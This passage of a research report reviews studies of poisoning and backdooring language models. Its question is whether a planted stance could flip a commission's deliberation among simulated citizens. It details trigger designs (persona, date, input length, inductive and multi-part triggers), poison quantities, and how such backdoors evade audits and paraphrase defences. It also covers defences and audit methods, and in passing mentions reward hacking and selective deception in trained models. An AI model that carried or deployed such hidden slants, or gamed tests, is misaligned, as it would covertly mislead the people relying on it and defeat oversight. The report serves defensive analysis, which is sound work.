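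Poisoning a larger share of the training examples did not reliably strengthen the effect. Virtual prompt injection worked about as well with 5% of examples poisoned as with 100%. Plain fine-tuning on negative answers about OpenAI had almost no effect at 5%, 33% or 50%, but the effect rose to 0.58 when every example was poisoned.

The researchers then tried to remove the bias with two existing defences, neither of which requires knowing the trigger. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its internal activity changes more smoothly from one layer to the next, on the theory that triggers disrupt this smoothness. It failed against virtual prompt injection, where average negativity stayed at 0.39 to 0.44. In one case, negativity about Biden rose from 0.45 to 0.67. CROW also did serious unintended damage. Average MMLU scores for the negatively trained models fell to between 0.29 and 0.40, and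 some of the positively trained models became more negative than the original.

CleanGen did much better. It runs a clean reference model alongside the suspect model, and when the suspect model gives a word a far higher probability than the reference does, it uses the reference's word instead. Average negativity went back to 0.13 or 0.14, with little or no loss of general ability. But the reference in this test was the original Llama-2, the model the attack had started from. A commission that had the untampered original would have no reason to run the suspect copy. The test did not show how well CleanGen would work with a merely similar model as the reference.

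### Pushing a model the way it already leans

Training the model to be positive hardly lowered its negativity score. The lowest score Das and colleagues recorded was 0.10, compared with 0.13 for the untouched model, and preference training sometimes raised it to as much as 0.22. Their main explanation, which Yan and colleagues had also suggested, is that the model was already positive and had little room to become more so.

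A simpler problem is the scale. GPT-5-nano's instructions assign 0 to answers with no negativity as well as to positive and supportive ones, so a balanced answer about OpenAI and a gushing one could both score 0. The untouched model's score of 0.13 shows that it was rarely negative, but not that it was already positive. The training might have made it far more enthusiastic without changing the score much.

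Yan and colleagues counted positive answers directly, using the same subjects but a different model. They found that positive training worked. The table shows their results with 1% of the data poisoned. The last column uses odds, the share of answers with the chosen tone divided by the share without it.

| Subject and direction | Before | After | Change in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
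| OpenAI, negative | 6% | 72% | 66 | 40 |
| OpenAI, positive | 82% | 97% | 15 | 7.1 |
| Abortion, positive | 35.5% | 73% | 37.5 | 4.9 |
| Abortion, negative | 10% | 32% | 22 | 4.2 |
| Biden, positive | 82.5% | 93% | 10.5 | 2.8 |
| Biden, negative | 0% | 44.5% | 44.5 | Undefined |

Positive training looks weaker on OpenAI than on abortion when measured in percentage points, but stronger when measured in odds. On abortion, the only subject where the clean model was not already mostly positive, positive and negative training changed the odds by about the same factor. The larger multipliers are rough, because at 97% only six of 200 answers fall on the other side. Even so, much of the apparent difficulty of training a positive bias seems to come from the clean model already being mostly positive. OpenAI is an exception, because negative training changed the odds there much more than positive training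 did.

Das and colleagues offer a second explanation, that positive text is harder for the model to learn. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so a higher figure means less predictable text. For Biden it was 7.24 on the positive training answers and 5.39 on the negative ones, and the other two subjects showed smaller gaps in the same direction. This seems to conflict with the first explanation, because a model already inclined to be positive should have had lower perplexity on the positive answers. Perhaps the model was mild by default, and both sets of training answers were more extreme than anything it would normally write.

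Newer models can learn a positive bias. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, used a covert form of data poisoning to give several models a liking for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They then used 50 differently worded questions to ask each model for its favourite religion, leader and so on. In one set of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named Reagan 80% of the time, Catholicism 64%, the UK 50% and Stalin 33%. Models trained on clean data almost never named them, so the rates had plenty of room to rise. In a wider test with 30 public figures, those a model already admired tended to gain slightly more, though the trend was noisy in the largest model. If an existing lean made further training ineffective, we would expect those figures to gain less.

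Odds are also a natural way to think about the commission's private yes-or-no question. A language model gives each possible next word a score and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them. If training raises the score for "yes" by a fixed amount, it multiplies the odds of yes by a fixed factor $k$:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = k\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Multiplying the odds of a no by about 1.5 moves the commission's result from 55% yes to 45%. If the result without tampering were 90% yes, the same factor would lower it only to 86%, or raise it to 93% if applied the other way. These figures assume that all 600 citizens have the same probability of saying yes, which they wouldn't. Someone who pushes a model the way it already leans therefore gains few points. They may not need many, because they already have the majority, and a change of three points is hard for an auditor to see. Reversing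 a 90% majority would take a factor of more than nine and change the result by more than 40 points.

A factor of 1.5 is smaller than anything in the table. Stances on a moral question may well be harder to move than tone about a company. If they move as easily, a weak version of training that researchers did years ago would shift them enough to flip a close vote.

### How much poison it takes

The figure of 250 poisoned documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text of each. Although the larger models trained on far more clean text, 250 documents were enough at every size, while 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016%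 of the training text.

The model learned a crude, fixed response from those documents, producing gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared. In smaller experiments, the trigger made a model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. The researchers say future work should test whether more complex behaviours need more data.

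The amount of clean text might matter a good deal when planting a stance, because the stance has to compete with clean text on the same subject, whereas an arbitrary trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else in the training text. When Draganov and colleagues planted preferences, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the share of poisoned examples determined the result rather than the number. Their method also differs from that of Souly and colleagues in other ways, so the two studies are not strictly comparable.

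Among pretraining studies, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether poisoning can give a model a stance. Graf and colleagues planted short texts that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing or Airbus, then checked which name the model gave a higher probability in a sentence of praise. The poison made up between 0.001% and 0.1% of the training text, in models with up to 1.3 billion weights. It clearly shifted the preference, though much less after the models had been fine-tuned as assistants. For the largest model, the smallest dose was about 520,000 tokens, not far from the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But the effect was most consistent across model sizes at the higher doses, and Graf and colleagues varied the share of poisoned text rather than holding the number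 of documents fixed, so their results don't establish that 250 documents are enough to give a model a stance.

Fine-tuning takes less text in absolute terms. Yan and colleagues needed 52 examples, and Chen and colleagues found that 100 partisan answers about gender moved Llama-2 strongly on race and the economy. So few examples are enough partly because little else in the fine-tuning data covers the same topic. A general-purpose set of 52,000 examples probably contains very few about Joe Biden, so 52 slanted ones may be most of what the model learns about him at that stage. A contractor who writes all of a developer's examples on one moral question would have similar influence over what the model learns about that question.

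### Tone and conclusions

Most of this research measured tone, or how warmly a model writes about something. This includes the work on model spinning and virtual prompt injection, and the negativity scores of Das and colleagues. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of poisoned models, includes a more recent example, a model trained to be negative about a single named person whenever that person comes up. A model's tone can easily differ from its stance. A model could describe abortion as painful and sad in every answer and still conclude that it should be legal, and a sentiment score would count those answers as negative.

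Planted favourites and preferences between companies are closer to stances, since the model picks a side. But the model can name Reagan as its favourite leader without making an argument, and in that respect the answer resembles a fixed output.

Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence that training can change a model's conclusions. Their models took positions on policy and gave reasons for them, and the positions reversed after training. This does not establish that the reasoning changed, because the training answers contained both a conclusion and its supporting arguments. A model could have learned which side to take and then produced the arguments that usually go with it. One test would be to give the model a new and decisive argument against its trained side and see whether it gives way as often as a clean model does. Whether the reasoning changed may not matter much to an attacker,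 provided the arguments sound right.

None of these studies tested a fixed output, a shift in tone and a reasoned change of conclusion under the same conditions. The one direct comparison of the first two found the fixed output harder to train, although it would seem the easiest of the three and a reasoned change of conclusion the hardest. Yan and colleagues also trained Alpaca to insert a particular line of code into its programming answers. This had no effect until the poison fraction reached 0.5%, ten times the fraction that was enough to shift tone about Biden. They suggest that the line was hard to learn because it was unrelated to the question and could go anywhere in the answer. A slant that fits naturally into the answer may be easier to learn than a crude one that doesn't.

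The use of older models weakens all of this work. Llama-2 dates from 2023, and even GPT-4.1 is well behind the models that a commission would use today. Size does not seem to protect a model. Chen and colleagues moved GPT-3.5 further than Llama-2, and Draganov and colleagues' attack affected more of the public figures in larger models, while Yan and colleagues found little difference in tone between models with 7 and 13 billion weights. These results are limited evidence about models that reason at length before they answer. Such models might detect that a trained conclusion doesn't follow from their own arguments, or might just produce better arguments for it.

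Language models also did nearly all of the scoring. GPT-4 wrote the partisan answers in IdeoInst and also judged which side the trained models were on. Chen and colleagues compared its labels with those of three human annotators and two other models and found high agreement. Das and colleagues did no such check, and they recommend that future work compare their scores with human judgements.

The largest gap in this evidence is between an assistant and a simulated person. Fine-tuning has also shifted the views of simulated debaters, but the studies above all tested the model's ordinary answers, with no persona prompt. When Alpaca turned negative on Biden in 40% of its answers, nothing in the prompt favored him. A persona prompt might, for example by including an interview in which a lifelong Democrat explains at length why she voted for him.

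## What could trigger a planted stance

Anyone who asked the poisoned Alpaca about Joe Biden could see its slant, because the subject was the trigger. An attacker can make a slant harder to find by adding another condition, such as a date, a particular word, or the kind of person the model is simulating. Researchers have built backdoors with all three kinds of condition, though usually to produce harmful or fixed outputs rather than to change a stance.

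### Kinds of trigger

| Condition | How it might work in the commission's run | What a test must contain |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model gives the future less weight whatever the subject | Almost any set of moral questions |
| Fixed word | The shift appears if the briefing contains a certain word | That word |
| Topic | The shift appears on any question about future people | A question on the topic |
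| Combination | The shift needs a question about future people and a prompt that mentions a public body | Both at once |
| Date or deployment cue | The shift appears after a certain year, or only in what looks like real use | The right date or setting |
| Persona | The shift appears only in simulated parents | A simulated parent |

A planted stance shift needs a trigger, so a constant lean doesn't count as one. Fixed trigger words can be hard to guess because they can be ordinary. Das and colleagues used a dozen, most of which could turn up in any conversation.

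Finding one trigger does not rule out others. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes earlier attacks that put several triggers into the same model, each of which works alone. It also describes attacks that split a trigger across parts of the prompt, so that an incomplete set looks harmless. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, adds conditions that build up over several turns of a conversation. Matsuoka argues that exhaustive testing is especially difficult for triggers like these because the possible combinations multiply and depend on the whole system around the model. For example, if persona prompts draw on 200 possible facts, there are 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million sets of three.

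A trigger can also be something no user typed. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) shows that input length can act as a trigger, alone or combined with a word. In Zhang, Guan and colleagues' *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), the trigger is a word the model wrote earlier in the conversation. A simulated deliberation has long inputs, and the model writes most of them, so a short test question could easily fail to set off either kind of trigger.

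### What a second condition costs the attacker

If the topic is the only trigger, the shift appears whenever the commission asks the model about future people. However it asks, it will keep getting something near 45% yes, but it has no way of knowing that the figure would have been 55% without the planted stance.

A second condition can hide the shift completely from a test that doesn't meet it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights to favour redistribution only when a prompt both claims an official federal affiliation, such as a job at the Department of Justice, and asks for a policy position. Someone who only mentions the job, or only asks about policy, sees nothing unusual. The researchers wanted to imitate a model that shows its slant only to people who are worth persuading and unlikely to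 expose it. An auditor posing as an ordinary member of the public could ask this model thousands of policy questions and conclude that it was fine. Lamerton and Roger's narrow loyalty was also highly selective, appearing in at most one in forty of the conversations that lacked its condition.

But a rare condition is of little use for changing the result of a deliberation. If a share $f$ of the citizens meet the condition, and it lowers their probability of saying yes by $\delta$ on average, the result for the whole group falls by

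$$f \times \delta.$$

The commission's result fell from 55% to 45%. Even if the trigger changed every yes to a no among the citizens it reached, it would have to reach about 110 of the 600 citizens (18%), assuming they were initially as likely to say yes as the others. The number could be smaller if the affected citizens then persuaded others.

Most backdoor research concerns attacks that need to work only once, such as making a software agent send a fraudulent bank transfer. In *You Are the Trigger*, a study of speech models, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) contrast these with backdoors that slant what a person appears to say. Each activation of such a backdoor gains the attacker a little, so the attacker wants it to activate as often as possible.

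An attacker who wants to bias a deliberation therefore needs a trigger that is common in real deliberations and rare in tests. A persona prompt would fit well, because all 600 citizens have one and the studies of slanted training described above tested their models without any.

A second condition also lets the auditor use the same model, without that condition, as the clean reference. If the topic alone is the trigger, all of the model's answers on it are shifted, so the reference has to come from somewhere else. In the redistribution example, an auditor who deleted the claim of federal employment would see the slant disappear. The comparison is less clear when the condition could affect a real person's opinion. Real federal employees may well favor redistribution more than other people do, in which case some of the gap would be accurate simulation.

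### Personas as triggers

Krčo and colleagues showed that a model can treat one person differently from everyone else. They trained speech-recognition models to misreport a chosen speaker, with that person's natural voice as the trigger. In the basic version, the models replaced whatever the target said with a fixed phrase. One model did this for 90.2% of the target's recordings and 1.7% of other people's, and another did it for 97.0% and 0%. Reading a transcript wouldn't reveal the trigger, because the text doesn't record the speaker's voice, whereas a persona prompt stays in the written record.

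Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested something closer to a simulated deliberator. They trained 120 versions of two small models, each to show one of four habits under one of 15 system prompts, and checked whether the habit also appeared under the other prompts. One habit, mentioning goblins, came from a real case at OpenAI, where training had rewarded creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona and goblins then appeared in conversations where they didn't belong.

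How far a habit spread depended partly on the prompt it was learned under. Before any training, Zhao and colleagues measured how much the model's internal activations under each prompt differed from those under its default persona. The greater the difference, the more the habit tended to stay with its original prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. If stances behave the same way, a shift trained under a character far from the default would mostly stay with that character, and a test of the plain assistant would miss it. Whether they do is very uncertain, because the habit concerned goblins rather than a moral view, and the prompts included characters such as an angel and an amnesiac, who are quite unlike a simulated deliberator such as a retired farmer.

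### Conditions a model infers from harmless examples

In an inductive backdoor, the model infers the unwanted behaviour from a pattern across training examples that look harmless individually, and no single example shows the behaviour itself. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind that Betley and colleagues published in 2025. Training examples dated to one future year had Israeli content, while those from the three years before it featured dishes from a random mix of other countries. The trained model then favoured Israel on subjects unrelated to the training. When asked for the world's best intelligence agency in a prompt that included the future year, it named Mossad.

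*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) describes another experiment by Betley and colleagues. They trained a model on data that was 97% ordinary. The rest combined harmless facts about Hitler with an instruction on how to format the answer. The model then behaved badly across a wide range of subjects, but only when the prompt contained the formatting instruction.

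Neither experiment dealt with a contested moral question, but the one about dates did change the model's judgement about intelligence agencies, using examples that contained no such judgement. Someone who checked the data one example at a time would have seen only a list of dishes and flagged nothing.

Inductive backdoors may also be harder to find inside the model. Mahmoud and colleagues had found a few internal features that several ordinary backdoors share, and suppressing these features often weakened those backdoors. But when they reproduced the date experiment on a Qwen3 model, the shared features barely responded. Only two other features reliably controlled the bias, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel, so an auditor would almost have to suspect the subject already to find them.

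Conditional behaviour can also appear by accident. Saxena trained three models only on harmful medical advice, with the formatting instruction in every training example. The models gave badly misaligned answers to unrelated questions between 12.2% and 22.8% of the time with the instruction, and at most 1.0% of the time without it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports unplanned backdoors from inoculation prompting, a training technique meant to stop bad habits from spreading. So even if the commission found a trigger, that would not show that anyone planted it.

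### Replaying and rewording the real inputs

An auditor who receives a model with no history has to guess what might trigger it. The commission is much better placed because it has every persona prompt, briefing and transcript from its run. The trigger must be in those records or in hidden text that the model's provider added. It can't be very rare if it reached a hundred or so citizens.

The commission can therefore rerun the saved inputs, changing one thing at a time. It can give the same transcript to a different persona, alter the date, or cut the mention of a public body. Each version needs several hundred answers, since a model's answers also vary by chance. The commission should replay whole transcripts rather than just the final question, in case the trigger was the length of the discussion or something a simulated citizen said in the first round.

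Rewording the inputs is an unreliable test for a trigger. It assumes that a paraphrase destroys the trigger and preserves the meaning of everything else, as *Probe before You Talk* (2025) explains. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) tested paraphrasing on backdoored models that write code for designing computer chips, where the attacks worked more than 82% of the time without a defence. After paraphrasing, one attack still worked 61% of the time on one model, 32% on a second and 14% on a third. GPT-5 did the paraphrasing, and in some other attacks it may have kept the trigger words.

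Saxena's models responded to the meaning of a trigger as well as its wording. One of them gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time with the original formatting instruction, about 10 or 11% with two rewordings, and less than 0.2% with no instruction. With a different trigger, based on a well-known saying, one variant worked better than the original.

A drop by half would still be a useful warning, but untampered models are sensitive to wording too, so the commission would need to try the same rewordings on a clean reference model before drawing any conclusion. Deleting words one at a time has a similar problem. *Probe before You Talk* reports that deleting an important word can change the answer even when the prompt contains no trigger. Deleting "future" from the commission's question, for example, would change the question's meaning. The paper also reports that the method can't handle a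 trigger made of several words.

None of this does much against a topic trigger. However the commission words a question about future people, it is still about future people.

### Freezing the weights before writing the question

The commission could also choose its model and store a copy of the weights before it writes the question and draws up the personas. No one could then train in a shift aimed at the exact question, the briefing or the particular citizens, though nobody seems to have tested this precaution. It works properly only with a model whose weights the commission can download, because the commission can't check what a company is running on its own servers.

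The commission also has to use the same frozen copy that it tested. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Your Steps*, built models that behave normally until somebody fine-tunes them, even on harmless data, and then show the attacker's chosen behaviour. If the commission tested a frozen model and then fine-tuned it on survey answers to make its simulated citizens more realistic, the fine-tuning might activate a shift that the tests could not have found.

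Freezing should protect a deliberation about where to build a particular reservoir quite well, since few attackers would have thought of it in advance. It offers much less protection for the questions that a long reflection would take up. Philosophers have argued for decades about how much future people matter and what humans owe to animals, and people will very likely put these questions to simulated citizens. An attacker could therefore shift a model's stance on these questions through training today and wait for the model to be used in a deliberation about them.

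The attacker would still not know the wording, the personas or the briefing, so the trigger would have to be broad, perhaps the topic itself or the presence of a persona prompt. A trigger that broad is also more likely to shift the model's stance on related subjects such as public debt, which gives the auditor more places to look.

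## Whether a stance trained into the model reaches the people it simulates

The commission uses persona prompts to have the model answer as 600 simulated citizens, and never asks for the model's own view. Persona prompts don't fully determine the answers, so a stance trained into the default persona can still affect the result. The best evidence of how large this effect is comes from an experiment on simulated political debates.

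### Debates that drift towards the model

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had a language model write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats. Each story drew on the party's position on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, the four subjects that most divided the parties in a Pew survey. The researchers also created a default agent, whose entire prompt was "You are an American", to show the model's position when the prompt named no party.

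In the main debates, a Republican, a Democrat and the default agent took turns speaking. Before the debate and after each round, every agent rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10. The researchers kept these ratings out of the transcript, so no agent could see anyone's earlier ratings. They ran each debate 40 times with different personas and averaged the ratings.

The default agent's position hardly changed, and the partisans moved towards it, mostly in the first round. On three of the four topics its position was closer to the Democrats', so the Republicans moved the most. On illegal immigration it didn't clearly favour either party, and both moved towards the middle. The results were similar in GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B, although in Mistral only the partisan further from the default agent moved.

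The simulated Republicans also became more moderate when they debated only other Republicans, which compromise with Democrats would not explain. Real people seem to do the opposite. Taubenfeld and colleagues cite an experiment in England in which like-minded groups of Labour or Conservative supporters became more polarised.

*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) partly repeated the study with newer models and more detailed life stories. A separate model scored what the agents said, so the agents' self-ratings can't explain the drift. The Republican agents again moved towards the neutral agent. Pairs from the same party again rarely became more extreme, but on some topics they did once a neutral agent joined them, so like-minded agents don't always become more moderate. Models also differ in where they pull a discussion.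 In simulated discussions of medical diagnoses, *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found a pull of similar strength across model families. In Llama-3.1-70B the pull was towards a hidden prior opinion far from the agents' starting opinions, whereas in gpt-oss-20b the starting opinions were enough to explain the outcome.

### The same people on a retrained model

The drift alone doesn't prove that the model's lean moved the partisans. Perhaps Republican positions are harder to defend in a polite conversation, whichever model is used. To test this, Taubenfeld and colleagues asked a partisan persona 100 neutrally worded political questions, collected 20 answers to each, and fine-tuned Mistral on the 2,000 answers. They then reran the debates with the original persona prompts, so that only the model had changed.

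After the model was trained on Republican answers, the agents in the debates rated climate change, gun violence and racism as less serious, and illegal immigration as more serious. Even the simulated Democrats did so, though their life stories had not changed. Training on Democratic answers moved the ratings the other way or left them almost unchanged, as one would expect from a model that already leaned Democratic.

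The table shows how far the Republican training moved the default agent's rating of racism in the last round of debate. Training could adjust more of the model in the heavier versions. HellaSwag tests common-sense inference.

| Version of Mistral | Default agent's rating of racism | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.4 | 83.6% | 59.0% |
| Fine-tuned, lightest version | 5.1 | 81.8% | 57.6% |
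| Heavier | 4.3 | 81.2% | 56.3% |
| Heavier still | 2.5 | 79.7% | 54.3% |
| Heaviest | 1.9 | 73.8% | 48.6% |
| Preference training | 0.4 | 81.4% | 57.0% |

With plain fine-tuning, larger shifts in stance reduced the model's general ability more. Preference training produced the largest shift but lowered the model's score by only about two points on each test, a drop few users would notice.

The fall from 8.4 to 0.4 is in the default agent's ratings, not the simulated partisans'. Taubenfeld and colleagues show the partisans' ratings only in graphs. Those ratings clearly move, but the paper gives no comparable figure for how much of the change reached the partisans.

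Some of the partisans' movement may also have come from the discussion. The retrained model wrote all three parts, so the simulated Democrat heard different arguments from the default agent and the Republican than before the retraining. Questioning each agent privately before the discussion would better separate the direct effect of retraining from the effect of the discussion.

The experiment also differs from a planted stance shift. The researchers trained the model openly and used no trigger. They changed its whole political outlook rather than its stance on one question, so an ordinary test of political bias would have caught the change. The model, Mistral 7B, is also small and dates from 2023. Even so, no other study comes as close to a direct test, and this one shows that a persona prompt with a stated political position does not fully protect a simulated person from changes to the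 underlying model.

### What a contrary prompt blocks

Zhao and colleagues, whose work on goblins and system prompts was discussed with persona triggers, also measured how much of a trained change survives a prompt that contradicts it. They took a small Qwen3 model that refused every harmful request in their test and trained it to accept them. With no system prompt, the trained model accepted all of them. With a system prompt telling it to refuse harmful requests, it still accepted 26.2%, while the original model accepted none.

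So an explicit contrary instruction blocked about three quarters of the change. Few persona prompts address a commission's question that directly. A two-hour interview with a retired farmer might cover his debts, his church and his grandchildren without mentioning people who will be alive in three hundred years. The model then has to guess his view, and a trained stance probably has the most influence on answers that the prompt leaves open.

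Training can also change how simulated people answer moral questions even when the training data mentions neither people nor morality. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four large models on code with security holes. Earlier work had found that such training makes models behave badly on unrelated subjects. Costa and Vicente then gave each model 100 personas and had each persona answer a 30-item moral questionnaire ten times, rating each item from 0 to 5.

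The simulated people gave more extreme answers. In GPT-4o, the share at 0 or 5 rose from 19% to 73%. Training on secure code also raised it, to 48%, so fine-tuning itself caused much of the change, rather than the harmful content. The spread between the personas' average answers grew by 70% across the four models, so the personas didn't all merge into one. A test of general knowledge showed no clear loss of ability.

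Nobody chose the direction of this change, so it isn't a planted stance. But it shows that fine-tuning without any persona prompt can change how simulated people answer moral questions. It also complicates comparisons between two versions of a model, because harmless training on code alone may make 600 simulated citizens answer differently.

### Why some habits spread between personas

Zhao and colleagues use what they call the persona hierarchy model to explain why the effects of some training spread further than others. They propose that a language model has one default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt, and local personas that only particular prompts bring out. The effects of training that changes the default persona should therefore spread widely, while training that changes a local persona should mostly affect responses to the prompts that bring out that persona.

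They gave each of their 120 trained models a score for how narrowly its habit generalised:

$$N = B_{\text{same}} - B_{\text{other}}.$$

Here $B_{\text{same}}$ is how often the habit appears under the prompt used in training, and $B_{\text{other}}$ is its average rate under the other prompts. For the habit of reasoning briefly, they compared the length of the reasoning instead. A habit that appears equally often under every prompt scores zero. When they trained a Qwen3 model to mention goblins under a plain "helpful assistant" prompt, it did so in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others, a score of 16.6 points. With three other training prompts, the averages were 63.8% under the training prompt and 0.4% under others, a score of about 63 points.

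Zhao and colleagues measured how far each prompt was from the default persona by running 10,000 pieces of web text through the untrained model under that prompt and averaging its internal activations at the end of each text. The distance was the angle between that average and the default persona's. They treat the correlation between this distance and narrowness as a guide to which prompts will confine a habit better, but don't claim that it gives the exact amount of spread.

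Unusual prompts may differ from ordinary ones in other ways that confine a habit, so the correlation doesn't prove that distance is the cause. To test this, the researchers trained the Qwen3 model to respond to web text under a playful-mentor prompt exactly as its default persona would, which removed more than 90% of the distance between the two. Habits the model then learned under that prompt spread further. For reward hacking, where a model games a test instead of solving the problem, narrowness fell from 18.5 points to roughly zero.

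They also used activation patching to find where in the model's input a habit takes effect. They ran the trained model but replaced its internal activations at one place in the input with those of the untrained model. If the habit weakened, the replaced activations had been helping to produce it. They compared the system prompt with the fixed marker that opens the assistant's turn under every prompt. Narrow habits depended more on activations at the system prompt, and widespread ones more on activations at the marker. In one model that had learned reward hacking under the helpful-assistant prompt, patching the marker at a single layer cut reward hacking from 72% to 46%.

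The commission's citizens all have different persona prompts, but every reply opens with the same marker. If stances work like these habits, a developer who trains a view into the default persona will usually change the simulated citizens too, even if the developer knows nothing about them. Under the same assumption, a view trained under a distant persona, such as a mythical creature, will tend to stay with that persona, so it would be of little use to an attacker unless the commission simulated someone similar.

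Ordinary training may not confine a persona-triggered backdoor very well. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues trained a model to give bad financial advice only under a rare persona, then asked it general questions unrelated to finance. It gave misaligned answers 67.0% of the time under that persona and 27.7% of the time under other prompts. A modified training method, meant to stop habits from spreading, lowered the rate under other prompts to 2.4%. An attacker who used ordinary training would therefore probably leave evidence in the plain assistant's answers, but one who used the modified method might not.

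None of the four habits (mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, praising users' wrong answers and reward hacking) is a moral or political opinion. A few of the training prompts described ordinary occupations, such as secretary and merchant, but most prompts were only a sentence long. The study also shows which training prompts let a habit spread, but not which simulated people would resist it.

### Predicting how much gets through

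One could try to estimate the shift in simulated people from the shift in the default persona. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found a regular relationship of this kind in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* However, they use "persona" to mean a trait, such as giving unsafe advice, and study how it spreads from one topic to another rather than from one simulated person to another.

They fine-tuned five models from different families on, for example, unsafe medical advice, and measured how often each gave unsafe answers about medicine and about other subjects. Write $p_{\text{in}}$ for the rate on the trained subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ for the rate on a different one. The two rates followed

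$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope $\beta$ gives the share of a change that carries over on this scale. For a given pair of subjects, models of different sizes and families fell close to the same line.

The line also helped predict a model that the researchers had left out when fitting it, explaining a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice. But a single model could differ greatly from the others. When the researchers trained on unsafe advice about extreme sports and tested on medicine, four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66, while the fifth had a slope of 0.16. Sycophancy carried over almost completely, with a slope near 1. The slope for unsafe advice fell when they trained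 only the model's last few layers, so it depends partly on how the model is trained.

Suppose the same kind of line links the default persona to simulated citizens, with a slope of 0.6, and that both start at 55% yes. To bring the citizens down to 45%, an attacker would have to push the default persona down to about 38%. Anyone who asked the plain assistant the same question would then see a larger shift than the one in the deliberation. With a slope of 1, the two shifts would be equal. Nobody has measured the slope for stances, and a trigger that responds to persona prompts could break the relationship.

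### Would rich personas resist?

A researcher who builds simulated people from long interviews could object that most of this evidence concerns personas with little detail. The life stories that Taubenfeld and colleagues used were short, and the model wrote them itself. A transcript of a two-hour interview with a real person gives the model much more information, so it should rely less on its own leanings.

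The results from Park and colleagues partly support this. Their interviews averaged about 6,500 words. Prompts that combined the interview with survey answers closed about half of the gap that demographic prompts left between the simulated people's average answers and the real ones. They also removed about 60% of the simulations' exaggerated link between people's attitudes and their general ideology. But the richer prompts didn't help in economic games played for real money.

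The first of these results is the most relevant because a planted shift is a bias in the average answer. If rich prompts reduced a planted shift by the same proportion as they reduce the model's existing bias, a shift of twenty points under demographic prompts would still be about ten points under the richest ones, enough to reverse the commission's majority. But Park and colleagues did not test a deliberately altered model, and deliberate training might be easier or harder to override than a bias the model already had.

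Rich data helped less in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the original source of the small accuracy gains that Kinzinger and Hartmann report. Peng, Gui and colleagues ran 19 new studies with people who had already answered more than 500 questions, and compared each person's responses with those of a simulation built from the earlier answers. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between person and simulation was 0.20, against 0.15 with demographics alone and 0.08 with an empty persona. The simulated average differed significantly from the human average on 105 of the outcomes.

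The two projects' results may differ because of how relevant their information about each person was to the questions asked. Park and colleagues interviewed people about their lives and social views, which most of their survey questions also covered. The earlier answers in Peng and colleagues' data came largely from personality tests, cognitive tests and economic choices, while the new studies asked about things like hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. A question about the moral weight of future people looks more like the second case. Extra detail about a person should reduce the model's influence only when it bears on the question, so a commission could interview real people about their obligations to future generations.

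Details that a language model invents for a persona can skew the opinions simulated from it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, created about a million personas that ranged from bare census facts to free-form life stories. The more of the persona a model had written, the further the simulated opinions drifted to the left. In one simulation of the 2024 US presidential election that used the most detailed personas, every state voted Democratic. If the commission uses the same tampered model to write its citizens' biographies and to answer for them, a stance trained into the model could bias both the biographies and the answers.

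A summary of real data doesn't always help either. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8's deviation from the human reference data rose from 20.5 to 29.2 when it received a written persona summary instead of a few basic facts. The summaries helped some other models.

Training can also shift a model's views more than text in the prompt does. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) found that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on slanted economics answers moved its views on other subjects further than putting examples of those answers in the prompt. The comparison was uneven because the prompt held five examples and the training set 200. An interview transcript is much longer than five examples, so this is only weak evidence that a trained stance would outweigh a detailed persona.

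### The missing experiment

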